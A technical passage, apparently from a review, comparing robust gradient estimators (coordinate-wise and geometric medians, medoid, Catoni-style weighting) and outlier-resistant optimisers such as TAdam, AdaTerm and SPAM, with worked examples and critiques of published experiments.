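- The medoid is whichever of the M gradients has the smallest total distance to the others.
- Median of means splits the batch into groups, averages each group, and takes a median of the group averages.

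The geometric median has no explicit formula, but Weiszfeld's algorithm approximates it. The algorithm starts from a guess, weights each gradient by one over its distance from the guess, moves to the weighted average and repeats.

These estimates can differ a lot even without outliers. Suppose three examples have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values for each weight are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is zero and the weights don't change. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean.

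### Ten gradients in five pairs

In the earlier batch, nine gradients equal 1 and one equals −50. If we split the batch into five pairs, four pairs average 1 and the fifth averages −24.5. The median of the five averages is 1, while the mean of all ten gradients is −4.1.

Now suppose three gradients equal −50 and fall in three different pairs. Those three pairs each average −24.5 and the other two average 1, so the median is −24.5, which is worse than the ordinary mean of −14.3. If two of the bad gradients share a pair, the averages are 1, 1, 1, −24.5 and −50, and the median is 1 again. With random pairing, the three bad gradients land in different pairs with probability 2/3.

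| Estimate | One gradient of −50 | Three, in different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.1 | −14.3 |
| Median of the ten | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1 | −11.75 |
| Median of five pair averages | 1 | −24.5 |

Grouping gradients before taking the median weakens the protection. The median of ten values withstands any four bad ones, but the median of five pair averages is only guaranteed to withstand two. Grouping is still useful because it leaves fewer gradients to store, and because group averages are less skewed than single gradients, which brings their median closer to the mean.

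### Time and memory

*Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise via medoid mini-batch gradient* (Vukovic and Jakovetic, 2026) gives the extra time for the coordinate-wise median and the medoid. The table adds the other estimates, for M gradients of d weights each.

| Estimate | Extra time per step, of order | Gradient-sized vectors in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | dM log M | M |
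| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | dM | 3 |
| Geometric median | dM per iteration | M |
| Medoid | dM² | M |

The trimmed mean in the table needs little memory because the optimiser can process one gradient at a time, keeping only a running sum, a maximum and a minimum for each weight.

For the others, memory is usually the tighter limit. A gradient of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 takes about 0.5 GB at four bytes per entry. Storing one for each of 256 examples would take 127 GB, compared with 2.5 GB for five chunks.

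### Estimating a gradient as a mean

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) observe that the gradient of the risk is the mean of the examples' gradients, so estimating it robustly is the same problem as robustly estimating any other mean in many dimensions. Gradient descent can therefore use any robust estimator of such a mean without changing the loss.

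The estimates do not have to be exact. Suppose a loss with one weight has its minimum at w* and curvature μ, so that its gradient is μ(w − w*). Let the estimation error be at most a|w − w*| + c, with a below μ. The estimated gradient then has the right sign whenever

|w − w*| > c/(μ − a)

Descent with a suitable learning rate therefore approaches the minimum quickly until it is roughly this close, and may then stop making progress. Prasad and colleagues prove a version of this for many weights. Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, which excludes neural networks.

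For heavy-tailed data, they take the geometric median of group averages. With n gradients, it uses about 3.5 log(1/δ) groups, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

11 √(V log(1.4/δ)/n)

where V is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries. V must be finite, so the guarantee does not cover noise with infinite variance.

For the ordinary mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of √(V/(δn)). At δ = 1%, this is 10√(V/n), which is smaller than the geometric median's 24√(V/n). The geometric median has the smaller bound only when δ is very small. Training needs a small δ because a single bad step can do great damage. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at 1%, each step needs δ = 0.001%, which gives bounds of 316√(V/n) for the mean and 38√(V/n) for the geometric median, which needs 41 groups.

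### Why many dimensions are harder

Prasad and colleagues also consider data in which a share ε of the examples comes from an arbitrary distribution. A median works well when the model has only one weight, but small errors add up across many weights.

Suppose the correct gradients are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, and 10% of the gradients are bad, with every entry 0.5 above the true mean. None of these values looks unusual, but they raise each entry's median by 0.14. The error over d weights has length 0.14√d, which is 1.4 for 100 weights and 140 for a million.

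*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean with the best possible estimator, assuming only that the correct gradients have variance at most σ² in any direction. If a fraction ε of the gradients is corrupted and the model has d weights, the median and trimmed mean can have an error of order σ√(εd), while the best possible error is of order σ√ε, which is 1,000 times smaller for a million weights.

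Better estimators look at all the entries together. In the example with a million weights, the bad gradients lie 500 standard deviations from the correct ones along the direction in which all entries rise equally. They therefore greatly increase the variance in that direction. Prasad and colleagues use an algorithm by Lai and others that exploits this:

1. Remove the grossest outliers.
2. Find the half of the directions with the highest variance and the half with the lowest.
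3. Take the ordinary mean in the low-variance half, where bad gradients can have little effect.
4. Repeat the procedure in the high-variance half until one direction is left.

With unlimited data, the error is of order σ√(ε log d), so it hardly depends on the number of weights. It does not fall to zero, because more data does not reduce the share of bad data. The bound for finite data is much less useful for neural networks, because it becomes small only when the number of gradients is far larger than εd². For a million weights and ε = 10%, εd² is 10¹¹ gradients at every step. The covariance matrix would also have 10¹² entries.

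The method works well on small models. In linear regression with 10% outliers, its error stayed near 0.1 as the number of weights grew, while least squares, the Huber loss and the other methods tested got worse. Prasad and colleagues used 100,000 examples for 100 weights. They also reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks. The method's typical pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.13 for the best competing method. The best reconstruction possible with their model had an error of 0.05.

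In one experiment, the outliers had flipped labels. Ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean test example wrong, while the robust method's error grew only gradually with the share of outliers. However, these outliers also had enormously enlarged inputs, which made their gradients easy to recognise. A mislabelled photograph has an ordinary input, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would handle one.

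Another way to avoid the problem is to update one weight at a time, so that each estimate is one-dimensional. *Robust supervised learning with coordinate gradient descent* (2022) does this for linear methods, with about as much computation as ordinary training.

### Machines that send arbitrary gradients

Robust aggregation also defends against faulty or hostile computers. In federated learning, many devices compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server, which averages them. A single device can shift the average to any value by sending a false gradient.

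Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that up to q of m machines are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, know all the data and the server's program, and cooperate with each other. The set of Byzantine machines may change each round. The server sorts the machines into k fixed groups, averages the gradients within each group, and updates the model using the geometric median of those averages.

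The number of groups must be somewhat more than twice the number of machines that may be faulty, so that most groups contain no faulty machine. If 10 of 100 machines may be faulty, 25 groups of four would be enough. With one machine per group, the method can tolerate faults in almost half of the machines.

More groups make the estimate less precise, because each average covers less data. With N examples in total, the bound on the final error is of order √(dq/N), compared with √(d/N) when no machine is faulty, so ten faulty machines raise it by a factor of about 3.2. Chen, Su and Xu think this factor may be an artifact of their proof.

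The protection also weakens well before the faulty share reaches one half. If a share a of the group averages is bad and the rest lie within a distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within

2(1 − a)r/(1 − 2a)

This is 2.25r when 10% of the averages are bad, 6r at 40% and 51r at 49%.

The method needs only about log N rounds of communication. Its guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, data from one source divided evenly among the machines, and gradients at the optimum with tails no heavier than exponential. The guarantee therefore covers arbitrary values sent by a few machines, but does not cover power-law noise in the gradients from the remaining machines.

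### Discounting instead of discarding

A median uses only the order of the values, so it throws away most of what they contain. Holland and Ikeda instead apply Catoni's approach, described earlier for losses, to gradients, which reduces the influence of distant values gradually. For each weight, the estimate is the number θ that solves

Σ ψ((gᵢ − θ)/s) = 0

where gᵢ is example i's gradient for that weight and ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off at ±π/2.

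In the batch of ten, a scale of s = 5 gives θ = 0.12. Replacing the −50 with −5,000 hardly changes this, because ψ has already levelled off. With three gradients of −50, the estimate is −2.65, which has the opposite sign to the majority of the gradients but is much closer to them than the −24.5 from the pairs. The estimate also depends on s. At s = 10, a single −50 makes it negative, at −0.74.

Holland and Ikeda set s in proportion to the spread of the gradients and to √n, so rare correct gradients eventually count, as they do in Catoni's estimate. Their bound on the excess risk requires only finite variance, but it grows roughly as d²/n, so it is uninformative for a network with more weights than examples.

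They also criticise median of means on practical grounds. When there are few examples for the size of the model, only a few groups are possible, so the protection is poor. Simpler methods often suffice if there are enough examples for many groups.

Solving for θ takes several iterations for every weight at every step. *Robust descent using smoothed multiplicative noise* (Holland, 2018) avoids this with an explicit formula. It multiplies each gradient entry by random noise with mean 1, applies a soft cap directly to the result, and computes the exact average over the noise. Without the noise, the formula gives 0.42 for the batch of ten at s = 5, almost the same as clipping each gradient at 5.

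### The medoid method

Vukovic and Jakovetic split each batch into M chunks, average the gradients within each chunk, and update the model using the medoid of those averages. Finding the medoid requires only the distances between the averages, so it avoids the inner optimisation that the geometric median requires.

Their main result is that the medoid can have finite variance even when single gradients do not. With five chunks, the medoid can be far from the true gradient only if at least three of the chunks are. If the chance that one chunk's error exceeds u falls as u^(−p), the chance that three chunks' errors all exceed u falls as u^(−3p). The proof establishes only a weaker exponent of 2p, but this exceeds 2 for every p above 1, which is enough to make the variance finite. Using three chunks instead of five also gives finite variance if p is above 4/3.

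If the noise is also symmetric, the medoid's error has mean zero, and the method without clipping needs on the order of ε^−4 steps to reach a gradient of length ε. Clipping has the same rate under the same noise. For asymmetric noise, the proof requires either the reference-point correction described earlier or chunks that grow during training. In one simulation with growing chunks, 200 steps used 13.2 million noisy gradients.

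Vukovic and Jakovetic also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps with batches of 256, averaging the results over five runs:

| Method | Test accuracy | Training loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 77.1% | 0.00005 | 45 min |
| SGD, clipped at 5 | 77.2% | 0.00005 | 45 min |
| Median of means, 3 chunks | 76.7% | 0.00007 | 110 min |
| Median of means, 3 chunks, clipped at 5 | 77.2% | 0.00007 | 110 min |
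| Medoid, 3 chunks | 81.4% | 0.013 | 96 min |
| Medoid, 4 chunks | 81.3% | 0.047 | 119 min |

The medoid beat clipped SGD by about four points but took more than twice as long. Vukovic and Jakovetic attribute the gain to the medoid's tendency to ignore the most extreme gradients, which come from the hardest images. But the coordinate-wise median of means also limits the influence of extreme chunks, and it did no better than SGD.

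A simpler explanation may be that the medoid acts like a smaller batch. It uses the gradient of only one chunk, so with three chunks each step depends on about 85 images instead of 256. In a large network with Gaussian noise, this nearly triples the variance of the gradient, whereas the coordinate-wise median raises it by only about 35%. Smaller batches often improve accuracy on new data, and the medoid's higher training loss fits this explanation. The comparison lacks the natural control, plain SGD with batches of 85. All the accuracies are also low for ResNet-18, which usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10 when training includes randomly shifted and mirrored images.

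### Skewed gradients and small groups

For skewed gradients, the median differs from the mean even when all the data are correct. An exponential distribution with mean 1 has a median of 0.69. If samples are first averaged in groups of 10, the median of those averages is 0.967, and with groups of 100 it is 0.997. The bias is inversely proportional to the group size, and adding more groups of the same size does not reduce it.

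The same term appears in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analyses m machines with n examples each. If a share a of the machines is faulty, the error of the coordinate-wise trimmed mean is of order

a/√n + 1/√(nm)

up to logarithmic factors. The median has an additional error of order 1/n, although its guarantee needs weaker assumptions about the gradients.

Rare words are an extreme case. In the earlier example, the thousandth most common word is missing from 91% of 1,000-word batches. Suppose the optimiser takes a coordinate-wise median over five chunks of 1,000 words. A weight used only for that word then moves only when at least three chunks contain the word, which happens about one step in 170. The weight's average update is about 16 times too small. Even with perfect data, the median would make the slow learning of rare words described earlier much slower.

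Larger groups reduce this bias but give less protection against wrong examples. If 10% of examples are wrong, most groups contain none of them only if groups have six examples or fewer. Any group size that keeps out a given share of wrong examples also keeps out the same share of rare but correct ones. For example, if the −50 in the batch of ten is typical of a tenth of the data, the median of many group averages has the wrong sign with groups of six or fewer, and equals the full gradient with groups of ten.

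Small batches limit how well the median of chunk averages can work as a compromise between the mean and the median. With three chunks of 85 images, the median can withstand one bad chunk. But if 1% of labels are wrong, 57% of such chunks contain at least one wrong label.

Holland adds that the bias and the computation recur at every step of gradient descent, so errors can accumulate over a run. Stopping the search for a geometric median early saves time, but the estimator in use then differs from the one in the proof.

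### Use on large networks

ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, is the largest network in these experiments. Prasad and colleagues tested only linear and logistic models, so their results do not show how the method behaves on non-convex losses.

Training ResNet-18 with three chunks took 2.2 times as long as SGD, which was also a larger increase than the formulas predict. Vukovic and Jakovetic expected finding a medoid to add only modestly to the computation, because most of it goes into computing gradients. The extra time was perhaps larger because a graphics processor is less efficient on small chunks.

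Developers split large batches for language models into parts, which could serve as the chunks. In the GPT-2 experiment with 64 parts, however, computing a median would require storing all 64 gradients, about 32 GB, whereas clipping each part requires only a running sum. In *TAdam*, Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Sugimoto (2020) avoid median-based estimates because of their practical limitations and instead compare each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones.

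## Optimisers that discount unusual gradients over time: TAdam and AdaTerm

TAdam gives each new gradient less weight the further it is from the running average of earlier ones. Adam already keeps that average, so TAdam stores only one extra number per layer and doesn't need separate gradients from within the batch. Ilboudo and colleagues derived the weight by replacing the Gaussian distribution implicit in Adam's momentum with a Student-t distribution. AdaTerm later extended this approach to Adam's other statistics.

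### From a Gaussian average to a Student-t average

Suppose the recent gradients of a weight come from a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a value of m explains them, is a constant minus the sum of (gᵢ − m)²/2v. Let each gradient count 0.9 times as much for every step of its age. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero then gives

m = Σ 0.9^(t−i) gᵢ / Σ 0.9^(t−i)

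This is exactly Adam's bias-corrected momentum at β₁ = 0.9. Adam's momentum is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of a Gaussian's mean, which is sensitive to outliers because each gradient shifts the estimate in proportion to its distance from the current value.

For a layer with d weights and a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the log-likelihood of one gradient is

constant − ((ν + d)/2) log(ν + D), where D = Σⱼ (gⱼ − mⱼ)²/vⱼ

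D is the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of each weight's scale √vⱼ. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives a weighted mean:

m = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = (ν + d)/(ν + Dᵢ)

This does not yet give m directly, because every Dᵢ depends on it. An exact solution would need repeated passes over the old gradients. TAdam instead computes each weight once, using the average and the v from before the new gradient arrived, and never revises it:

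mₜ = (Wₜ₋₁mₜ₋₁ + wₜgₜ) / (Wₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Wₜ = ((2β₁ − 1)/β₁) Wₜ₋₁ + wₜ

W is a decaying sum of past weights. It starts at β₁/(1 − β₁), which is 9 for β₁ = 0.9, and stays there as long as every new weight is 1. Each new gradient then makes up 1/(9 + 1) = 10% of the new average, as in Adam. The update also becomes Adam's as ν goes to infinity, because the Student-t distribution then becomes Gaussian.

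### What the weight detects

TAdam computes one weight for each weight matrix and each bias vector, with ν = d by default. The formula then simplifies to w = 2/(1 + D/d), so only the mean squared deviation per coordinate matters. Starting from W = 9:

| Deviation in every coordinate | Weight w | Share of the new average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.22% |

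TAdam's weight is sensitive to unusual gradients even when the default tail index ν is large, because the weight uses all the coordinates together. A Student-t distribution with ν = 10,000 is practically Gaussian in any one coordinate. If 10,000 coordinates were independent and Gaussian, D/d would stay within 3% of 1 on about 95% of steps, and TAdam would behave almost exactly like Adam. A gradient with D/d = 100 is therefore very strong evidence that something unusual has happened to the layer as a whole.

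The method is much worse at detecting an outlier in one coordinate. Suppose one weight in a layer of 10,000 has a gradient 50 deviations from its running average, while the others are each one deviation away. D is then 9,999 + 2,500 = 12,499, which gives w = 0.89. The gradient still has a 9% weight in the new average, so the outlier moves that weight's momentum by 4.5 deviations, compared with 5 in Adam.

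In a bias vector with 100 entries, the same outlier cuts w to 0.074 and the share to 0.8%. TAdam then largely discards both the outlier and the 99 ordinary values.

Large layers have an advantage for rare words. In a table that represents 30,000 words by 100 numbers each, d = 3,000,000. If a rare word's row is ten deviations off in every entry, it adds only 10,000 to D, so the weight stays at about 0.998 and the model learns from the rare word almost as it would with Adam.

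### What TAdam leaves Gaussian

TAdam changes only the momentum, Adam's moving average of the gradients. It keeps v, the moving average of their squares, on the grounds that v averages about 1,000 gradients at β₂ = 0.999, compared with about ten for the momentum. But averaging over more gradients also makes an outlier's effect last longer.

In an earlier example, a single gradient of −50 follows a long run of 1s. With only one parameter, TAdam gives the outlier a weight of 0.0008, so the average gradient stays at 0.998 and TAdam avoids the 16 steps that Adam takes in the wrong direction. But v, the running average of squared gradients, still rises to 3.5, which slows later steps as much as in Adam. The larger v also roughly halves the distance that TAdam measures between the average and a second outlier of the same size.

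In the AdaTerm paper, Ilboudo and colleagues criticise TAdam, their own earlier optimiser, for mixing two assumptions about the gradients. The weight formula treats v as the scale of a Student-t distribution, but TAdam estimates v as if the gradients were Gaussian. The user also has to choose the degrees of freedom, ν, which then stays fixed for the whole run.

At-Adam, an intermediate version from 2021, estimates ν from how much the gradient's length varies. Let b be the recent variance of log‖g‖², minus a correction that is tiny for large layers. The estimate is

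ν = (1 + √(1 + 4b))/b

The formula gives ν = 3.2 when log‖g‖² has a standard deviation of 1, and about 200 when the standard deviation is 0.1. At-Adam then multiplies the result by d, because the raw estimate would make it reject too much. The formula comes from a method with its own estimates of the mean and scale, which At-Adam does not use.

### How AdaTerm estimates everything together

AdaTerm fits the mean, the scale and the degrees of freedom to the same Student-t distribution. No explicit formula gives ν, so each new gradient moves all three estimates one small step in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. Ilboudo and colleagues chose the step sizes so that these updates look like moving averages. With ν̃ = ν/d and D̄ = D/d, one step goes as follows:

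1. Compute the weight w = (ν̃ + 1)/(ν̃ + D̄), which equals TAdam's.
2. Turn it into a share τ = (1 − β)w/w_max, where w_max = (ν̃ + 1)/ν̃ is the weight at zero distance.
3. Update the mean: m ← (1 − τ)m + τg.
4. Update the scale: v ← (1 − τ)v + τ(s + Δs), where s is the squared deviation of g from the old mean and Δs is the larger of (s − D̄v)/ν̃ and a tiny positive constant.
5. Raise ν̃ slightly if the gradient was unremarkable, and lower it if the gradient was extreme.
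6. Move the weights by −ηm/√v, with Adam's kind of bias correction.

With the default settings, β = 0.9 and an initial ν̃ of about 1, a gradient makes up 10% of the new average if it equals the current average, 5% if it is one deviation away in each coordinate, and 0.1% if it is ten deviations away. The same β also controls how quickly the scale estimate v updates, so v averages over tens of steps instead of a thousand.

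AdaTerm's scale update depends on whether an outlier affects the whole layer or only a small part of it. Suppose every v is 1. If all coordinates are 50 deviations off, AdaTerm raises v to at most 1.1, compared with 3.5 for Adam and TAdam. If only one coordinate in 10,000 is 50 deviations off, AdaTerm raises that coordinate's v to about 223. Starting from zero momentum, its step for that weight is 0.15η, compared with 2.4η in TAdam. AdaTerm therefore handles the case that TAdam misses, but by dividing by a larger scale rather than by giving the gradient a low weight.

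The derivation needs several approximations. In step 4, the exact expression for Δs can be negative enough to push v below zero, so AdaTerm sets a floor. The floor makes the scale too large, which makes outliers look closer than they are. For Gaussian gradients in a large layer at ν̃ = 1, it inflates v by about 48%. Ilboudo and colleagues also tried an update based on the exact solution for v, but it was unstable and could produce invalid numbers.

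The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ν contains the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), which makes it hard to keep ν positive. AdaTerm replaces this slope with a simpler upper bound. In layers with 100 or more weights, even the bound is negative or close to zero, so ν could only fall. AdaTerm therefore replaces 1/ν with the larger 1/ν̃ in one term, as if the layer had a single dimension. Both changes favour a higher ν and so weaken the defence. To avoid rejecting too many gradients, the user sets a minimum for ν̃, which is 1 by default.

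With these changes, ν̃ rises whenever

w − log w < 1 + (ν̃ + 2)/(ν̃(ν̃ + 1))

At ν̃ = 1, a gradient lowers ν̃ only if it is more than about 4.6 deviations from the mean per coordinate. At ν̃ = 5, the threshold is about 2.8, so after a quiet period has raised ν̃, a less extreme gradient is enough to make the optimiser start discounting outliers more strongly again.

### Regression with Cauchy noise

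Both papers include regression problems that suit a Student-t model well. For TAdam, Ilboudo and colleagues trained a five-layer network to fit a sine wave under squared error. They added noise to each observation with a probability that ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran 50 trials at each level. One setting used Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.05 (the Cauchy distribution is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom). TAdam had a lower loss than Adam at every noise level, and its fitted curves varied less between runs.

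The noise suits these optimisers because it is symmetric and rarely large. Only about 3% of the Cauchy errors are larger than 1, the height of the wave, so a moving average can treat them as isolated events. The comparison also uses a loss for which Cauchy noise is particularly harmful, because the mean squared error over unlimited data is infinite. A Huber loss would directly limit the effect of each large error, but the experiment did not include one.

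AdaTerm's regression test used a more complicated curve, with 40,000 observations, batches of ten and again 50 trials per noise level. AdaTerm did better than TAdam and At-Adam, and its test loss stayed almost constant as the noise increased. If the noise again had a scale of 0.05, about 72% of batches would contain no error larger than 1, even when every observation was noisy.

Ilboudo and colleagues then varied the batch size from 8 to 64. All the optimisers did worse with larger batches, even without noise, because the fixed data set allowed fewer updates. Performance fell more for the robust optimisers, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of spotting a few bad examples among many good ones. Larger batches did not protect Adam from the noise either.

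A test on two-variable mathematical functions showed that an unusual gradient can also be correct. Ilboudo and colleagues ran 100 trials, randomly disturbing the position at which the optimiser measured the slope on up to 15% of steps. One function is nearly flat except for steep drops towards its minimum. Even without noise, At-Adam treated the steep gradients as noise and avoided the minimum. AdaTerm also paused there, but its ν̃ gradually rose until the optimiser accepted the gradients and reached the minimum. At-Adam's ν hardly changed with the amount of noise, whereas AdaTerm's fell as the noise increased.

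### Fake images and reinforcement learning

Ilboudo and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 image classifier on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. In the corrupted version, they replaced 20% of the training examples with fake ones and altered the colours of images with a probability of 25%. They set β₁ to 0.99, so an ordinary gradient had a weight of 1% in the new average. TAdam still did better than Adam.

This result is weak evidence of robustness to fake examples. TAdam also learned faster and generalised better on the unaltered data, so some of its advantage must have another cause. Also, if the fakes were shuffled among the other images, nearly every batch would contain a similar share of them, leaving TAdam few unusual batches to discount.

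The reinforcement learning test used PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with four random seeds per task and two learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.001. At the higher rate, Adam failed to learn good policies, while TAdam learned at both rates. Adam also failed completely on a double-pendulum balancing task.

Ilboudo and colleagues switched off gradient-norm clipping because its threshold is set by hand and could have hidden differences between the optimisers. They kept PPO's limit on the probability ratio. The results show that TAdam can work without norm clipping, but they do not show that it is better than Adam with clipping, which is the more practical comparison. The experiments also used only four seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning, where results often vary widely between runs.

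### AdaTerm's four practical tests

Ilboudo and colleagues ran AdaTerm and five other optimisers 24 times on each of four kinds of task:

- ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-100 images, with either correct training labels or 10% wrong ones.
- A recurrent network predicted the joint angles of a six-legged robot, one step or 30 steps ahead. For 30 steps it had to use its own earlier predictions as inputs.
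- An agent learned to control two simulated robots, Hopper and Ant, using values that it estimated itself.
- A small network imitated recorded behaviour from three expert Ant policies, with or without three extra recordings from a poor one.

AdaTerm was also tested with ν̃ set to infinity, which removes the Student-t weighting but keeps the optimiser's other features. Better performance means higher accuracy or reward, or lower error.

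| Test | Adam | TAdam | AdaTerm | AdaTerm, no robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, correct labels (accuracy) | 72.05% | 71.74% | 73.15% | 73.30% |
| Images, 10% wrong labels (accuracy) | 68.11% | 68.03% | 68.15% | 68.10% |
| Prediction, 1 step (error) | 0.0321 | 0.0320 | 0.0335 | 0.0328 |
| Prediction, 30 steps (error) | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper (reward) | 1,539 | 1,634 | 1,550 | 1,666 |
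| Ant (reward) | 863 | 2,273 | 2,021 | 1,413 |
| Imitation, experts only (reward) | 1,687 | 1,587 | 1,770 | 1,625 |
| Imitation, poor policy added (reward) | 1,401 | 1,347 | 1,411 | 1,404 |

On mislabelled images, the robust optimisers made no measurable difference. All six optimisers scored within 0.2 points of each other, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of any one of them (0.3 to 0.5 points). AdaTerm led by about a point on correct labels, but the version without robustness did equally well, so the Student-t weighting cannot explain the gain. All runs used label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability to the other classes and may have reduced the harm from wrong labels.

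The imitation results are similarly inconclusive. With the poor policy added, AdaTerm's reward was 10 points higher than Adam's, but the standard deviation between runs was about 200.

Robustness seems to matter much more when a model trains on its own estimates. On Ant, all three optimisers with Student-t momentum reached rewards above 2,000, while the three ordinary ones, including Adam, stayed below 900. AdaTerm without robustness reached 1,413, so roughly half of AdaTerm's gain over Adam came from the Student-t weighting. In the 30-step prediction task, removing robustness raised the error by a quarter, about four times the uncertainty in the difference. Hopper showed no benefit from robustness, even though its agent also learned from estimated values.

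AdaTerm had the worst result of all six optimisers in one-step prediction. Ilboudo and colleagues suspect that its short memory for v makes its steps too large. They expect AdaTerm to be a compromise in general. Adam can be better when there is little noise, and TAdam, with its fixed robustness, can be better when noise affects all the data.

### What the regret proofs establish

Both papers include a proof about regret, which is the total loss over all steps minus the total loss of the best fixed weights. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights. The proofs assume convex losses, weights confined to a bounded region and gradients of limited size. Neural network losses are not convex, and Cauchy noise under squared error makes the gradients unbounded.

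The printed regret bounds for TAdam and AdaTerm also do not show that either method converges. Both proofs use a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, so each bound contains a sum over all T steps in which the term for step t is proportional to √t. That sum grows as T^1.5 unless its other factors shrink enough to offset this, but the share that the old average keeps in TAdam stays near 90%, and the scale in AdaTerm has a positive lower limit. Regret can never grow faster than T under these assumptions, so a bound that grows as T^1.5 adds no information. The AdaTerm paper states a growth rate of √T, which does not follow from its bound.

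TAdam's second theorem compares it with Adam under the assumption that gradients eventually become Gaussian, which is when TAdam is least needed. Ilboudo and colleagues acknowledge a related gap for AdaTerm, whose bound does not account for the benefits of robustness and becomes tighter when the robustness is switched off.

### When the error becomes the recent average

A method that compares gradients with recent history can only discount an error that is unusual in that history. Suppose a layer's average is 0 with a scale of 1, and from some step onwards every gradient equals 10 in every coordinate. At first, TAdam gives the new gradient 0.2% of the weight in its average. But each low weight also lowers W, the total weight of the past, while the large squared gradients raise v, and both changes give later gradients more influence. TAdam's average gets halfway to 10 after 23 steps and 90%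 of the way after 29, compared with 7 and 22 steps for Adam. TAdam therefore delays the effect of a persistent error by fewer than 20 steps at these settings. This short delay is useful if the change is real, because the optimiser soon adapts to it.

Wrong labels scattered through a data set are persistent in this sense from the start. With 10% of labels wrong and batches of 256, as in AdaTerm's image test, about two thirds of batches contain between 21 and 30 wrong labels. They shift every gradient in a similar way, so the recent average contains the same shift. This is probably why the robust optimisers had no advantage in that test.

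Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, tested longer bursts of corruption. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and inserted four stretches of random images with random labels into training. Their baselines included Stable-SPAM, a variant of Adam designed to withstand gradient spikes, and optimisers with clipping. These optimisers still lost between 28 and 76 points of test accuracy in each of the third and fourth stretches.

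Their own system, OPAL, uses a language model to inspect training and rewrite the optimiser's code during the run. It lost 50 and 66 points in the first two stretches, no better than the baselines. It then added a rule to hold back batches whose loss was far above that of recent clean batches, and after some tuning it lost 12 points in the third stretch and none in the fourth. The test did not include TAdam or AdaTerm, but it shows that limiting spikes is a poor defence against errors that last. OPAL's rule worked partly because the same kind of corruption had occurred earlier, and because whole batches were bad.

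In a separate test, Bai and colleagues mislabelled 10% of 45,000 training images. A network trained with AdamW eventually reproduced all 4,500 wrong labels and reached 73.5% test accuracy. Two methods that do not depend on recognising unusual gradients did better. Averaging the network's weights over time, using 5,000 correctly labelled images to choose the average, raised accuracy to 77.5%. OPAL reached 78.6% with rising learning rates and a similar average.

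### Gradient spikes in language models

Later work on language models has mostly looked for spikes in the gradients of individual weights, which TAdam can miss. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined the first 1,000 training steps of models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. They counted a gradient as a spike if it was more than 50 times the average size for that weight. Spikes occurred in all types of layer, and some were 1,000 times the typical size. Spikes still occurred in a cleaner data set, but less often.

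Setting the spiked gradients to zero improved the final 60-million-weight model, which is direct evidence that they do more harm than good. Adam's slow-changing running average of squared gradients, v, helps explain the harm. If a weight's gradients normally have size 1, one gradient of 1,000 raises v to about 1,000, and the weight then moves at 3% of its normal pace. After 500 steps, it still moves at only 4%. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, also notes that a contaminated average can stay wrong long after the spike.

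SPAM changes Adam in two ways. It caps each gradient's magnitude at √(5000v), about 71 times the weight's recent gradient scale. It also resets both of Adam's averages every 500 steps, then raises the learning rate gradually over the next 150. With the cap alone, a spike could still raise v from 1 to about 6 and shrink the weight's updates to 41% of their usual size, so the reset is needed to remove the remaining effect.

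Huang and colleagues trained language models on web text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, where lower is better:

| Weights in the model | Adam | Adam with batch clipping | Adafactor | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.09 | 33.33 | 32.57 | 30.46 |
| 130 million | 24.91 | 24.88 | 23.98 | 23.36 |
| 350 million | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.74 | 17.42 |
| 1 billion | 16.13 | 15.22 | 15.19 | 14.66 |

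SPAM was best at every model size, but its advantage over clipped Adam fell from 8.6% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. The Adam baseline may also have been weak, since the paper quotes a perplexity of 15.56 from earlier work for Adam at 1 billion weights. Huang and colleagues present their theory as preliminary because it assumes convex losses and bounded gradients. The second assumption may exclude the spikes that the theory is meant to explain.

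SPAM performed worse when it reset its averages much more often than every 500 steps, omitted the gradual restart, or used a very low clipping threshold, which removes useful gradients. Even with a threshold of 5,000, the clipping rule by itself could treat a rare word as a spike. If a weight's gradient is 1 when its word appears and 0 otherwise, v decays so far that a second appearance more than about 1,600 steps later triggers clipping.

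Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-SPAM*, found that SPAM was the best of several optimisers for training with 4-bit numbers, but that it did not keep the overall size of the gradient stable and needed its learning rate tuned carefully. Their successor to SPAM, also called Stable-SPAM, adjusts the clipping threshold during training and adds further normalisation. It failed to withstand the longer bursts of corruption in Bai and colleagues' test.

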